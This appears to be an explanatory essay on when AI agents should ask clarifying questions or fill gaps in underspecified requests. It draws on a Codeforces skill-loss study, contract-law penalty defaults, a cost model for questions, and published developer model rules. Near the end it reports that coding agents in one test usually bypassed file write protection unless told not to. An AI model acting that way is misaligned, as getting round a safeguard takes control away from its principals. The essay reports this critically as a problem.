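People may never learn to give complete instructions if an assistant always fills in what they leave out. Yao looked for this kind of skill loss among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked some of these users to the rosters of two elite contests that prohibit AI and select entrants through qualifying rounds.

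Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from three signs in people's practice: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined the three into a score for each person's AI-style practice.

Among users not linked to the elite contests, a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Among users linked to the contests, there was no clear relation. But at the university contest, among people who had started competing since AI coding tools arrived, a shift of one standard deviation towards AI-style practice was associated with their team solving about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8.

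Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and the qualifying rounds keep out the first group. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The change in practice habits did not coincide with the release of ChatGPT, so it may partly reflect other trends. The difference between the two groups of users was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it depends on which users stayed active enough to count. When Yao included less active users, AI-style practice was associated with smaller gains among the elite users as well.

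The study also measures skill at programming rather than skill at specifying tasks. Someone who has an AI solve problems for them may get worse at solving them but better at describing them. Yao's results are therefore a reason to take the loss of skill seriously, but only weak evidence that assistants would cause it by making up for unskilled principals.

Whether people learn from an assistant seems to depend on how it helps. Yao describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students did mathematics with ChatGPT. A standard version raised their practice grades by 48 percent but lowered their grades by 17 percent on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. A clarifying question resembles a hint, because it shows the principal what the request left out and makes them supply it. A silent guess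 teaches them nothing, since they may never find out that something was missing.

People may also learn to be specific when being vague has consequences for them. Yao cites a study by Wang and Lee (2026) of 1.8 million prompts, which found that users who could see what their use cost began guiding the model with detailed prompts instead of letting it search for a solution. An assistant could apply this by reporting how much time it spent on work that a more detailed request would have made unnecessary.

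Not everyone needs to learn to delegate well. The nursery owner has the database cleaned once in fifteen years and would gain little from becoming good at delegating that job. Somebody who delegates every day should make a habit of considering any question that comes up in every job, and the assistant could point that out.

### How courts fill gaps in contracts

Courts have long had to decide what an incomplete contract requires. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguished two approaches. A court can supply the term that most parties would have wanted, or it can supply what they called a penalty default, a term that the better-informed party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to speak up before signing.

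Under American sales law, a court can fill in a reasonable price if a contract for goods omits one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. This makes sense because a court can look up the market price, whereas only the buyer and seller know how much they meant to trade, and they can easily write it down.

A penalty default can also lead one side to share information it would otherwise keep to itself. In the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits, because a late delivery would not ordinarily stop a mill and the carrier had not agreed to take that risk. A customer with an unusual amount at stake therefore has to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

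An agent that infers what most people would want follows the first approach. This works well for the "no marketing" notes, since hardly any business wants to lose them. An agent that refuses to delete anything until the owner defines "old" applies a penalty default. The owner knows how often customers buy fruit trees and can say so in a sentence.

But a penalty default gets a person to share information only if they know there is something to share. An owner who has never thought about couples sharing an email address can't mention them, so a penalty would hurt the owner without teaching the agent anything. Once the agent has read the records, it knows more about this issue than the owner does, so it should have the duty to raise it, in practice by asking a question.

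The two cases differ in ways that also favour asking. A court steps in after the deal has gone wrong, too late to find out what the parties would have agreed, but an agent can ask before it acts. A mill owner might hide how urgent a delivery is to avoid a higher charge, while the nursery owner has no reason to hide anything from an agent with no interests of its own. The nursery owner leaves things out through oversight or lack of time, and a penalty is a crude remedy for either.

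### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about everything would waste the time that delegation is meant to save. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, C the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of a question. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs q, while guessing costs pC on average. The agent should ask when

pC > q

Suppose the owner would need 60 minutes to redo the work after a wrong guess, but only 3 minutes to answer a question. If the guess has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, guessing takes up 6 minutes of the owner's time on average, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 3 percent, the average is 1.8 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even chance is q/C, the time to answer divided by the time to redo the work, which here is 5 percent.

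C depends on whether an action can be undone, and the answer often does too. The table adds two ways of dealing with old customers, with made-up figures in minutes.

| Action | Chance the guess is wrong | Cost if wrong | Average cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that takes an hour to redo | 10% | 60 | 6 | 3 | Ask |
| Work that takes an hour to redo | 3% | 60 | 1.8 | 3 | Guess |
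| Delete old customers from the only copy | 1% | 2,400 | 24 | 3 | Ask |
| Move old customers to an archive | 1% | 5 | 0.05 | 3 | Guess |

For the deletion, the break-even chance is 3/2,400, or one in 800. Trusting an agent's estimate of a chance that small would be rash. If it puts the risk at 0.1 percent when the true figure is 1 percent, it will expect guessing to lose an average of 2.4 minutes and go ahead, although the real average is 24. The same error would hardly matter for the archive. An agent should therefore ask before any serious action that it can't undo, however confident it is, unless the principal has clearly authorised that specific action. Often it can make the action reversible first instead of asking, since copying the database may take less of the owner's time than answering would.

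C should also include harm that nobody repairs. If a merge drops a "no marketing" note and the owner never finds out, nobody redoes any work, but a customer still gets unwanted mail. An agent that counted only the owner's time would guess too often when a mistake could affect other people.

An answer may lower the chance of error from p to p′ without eliminating it, in which case the agent should ask when (p − p′)C > q. With the 60-minute redo, a question that cuts the risk from 10 to 6 percent saves only 2.4 minutes on average and isn't worth asking. Agents therefore shouldn't ask people about technical details those people don't know.

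Grouping questions reduces the time each one takes. Suppose that 2 of a question's 3 minutes go to the interruption and 1 to the answer. Asking about a gap with a 3 percent risk saves 1.8 minutes on average, which is too little to justify a separate interruption. But if the agent already has to stop for something else, the question is worth adding because it takes only 1 more minute.

The agent doesn't need to judge anyone's ability under this rule, because people who write complete requests leave little to guess and so get few questions. The rule can still treat people unequally in two ways. If the agent bases p on what most users want, it will ask too few questions of people with unusual wishes. And if someone needs 10 minutes to answer because they find written English hard, the agent will guess more often, even though it may already understand such people least. Offering a few plain choices,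 or asking in the person's own language, would lower q for them.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published rules for how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI also told models to state their assumptions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, this was only a guideline, the kind of rule that users and developers can override most easily.

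Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and seek clarification when they are genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as posing a question while it continues to work or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action, according to the constitution, which is close to the rule derived above. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who asks for code doesn't have to be taught programming.

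Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts more weight on limits. THE Journal, a trade publication on technology in education, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Anthropic's constitution likewise says it is better for a model to report that it can't do a task than to get around a safeguard.

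The rules differ mainly in how much they leave to the model's judgment. "As appropriate" and "genuinely ambiguous" require the model to estimate how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do. A ban on working around the rules requires no such estimate, but it protects only limits that somebody has already set. If the nursery's agent can't open the file of customers who refuse marketing, the ban should stop it from breaking in, but doesn't settle whether it should merge the other records in the meantime or wait for the owner.

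Models also don't always follow published rules. The coding agents that Lim and Neo tested usually bypassed a file's write protection unless the project's own instructions forbade it. Until models respect such limits without a reminder, principals who know to write one will be better protected than those who don't.
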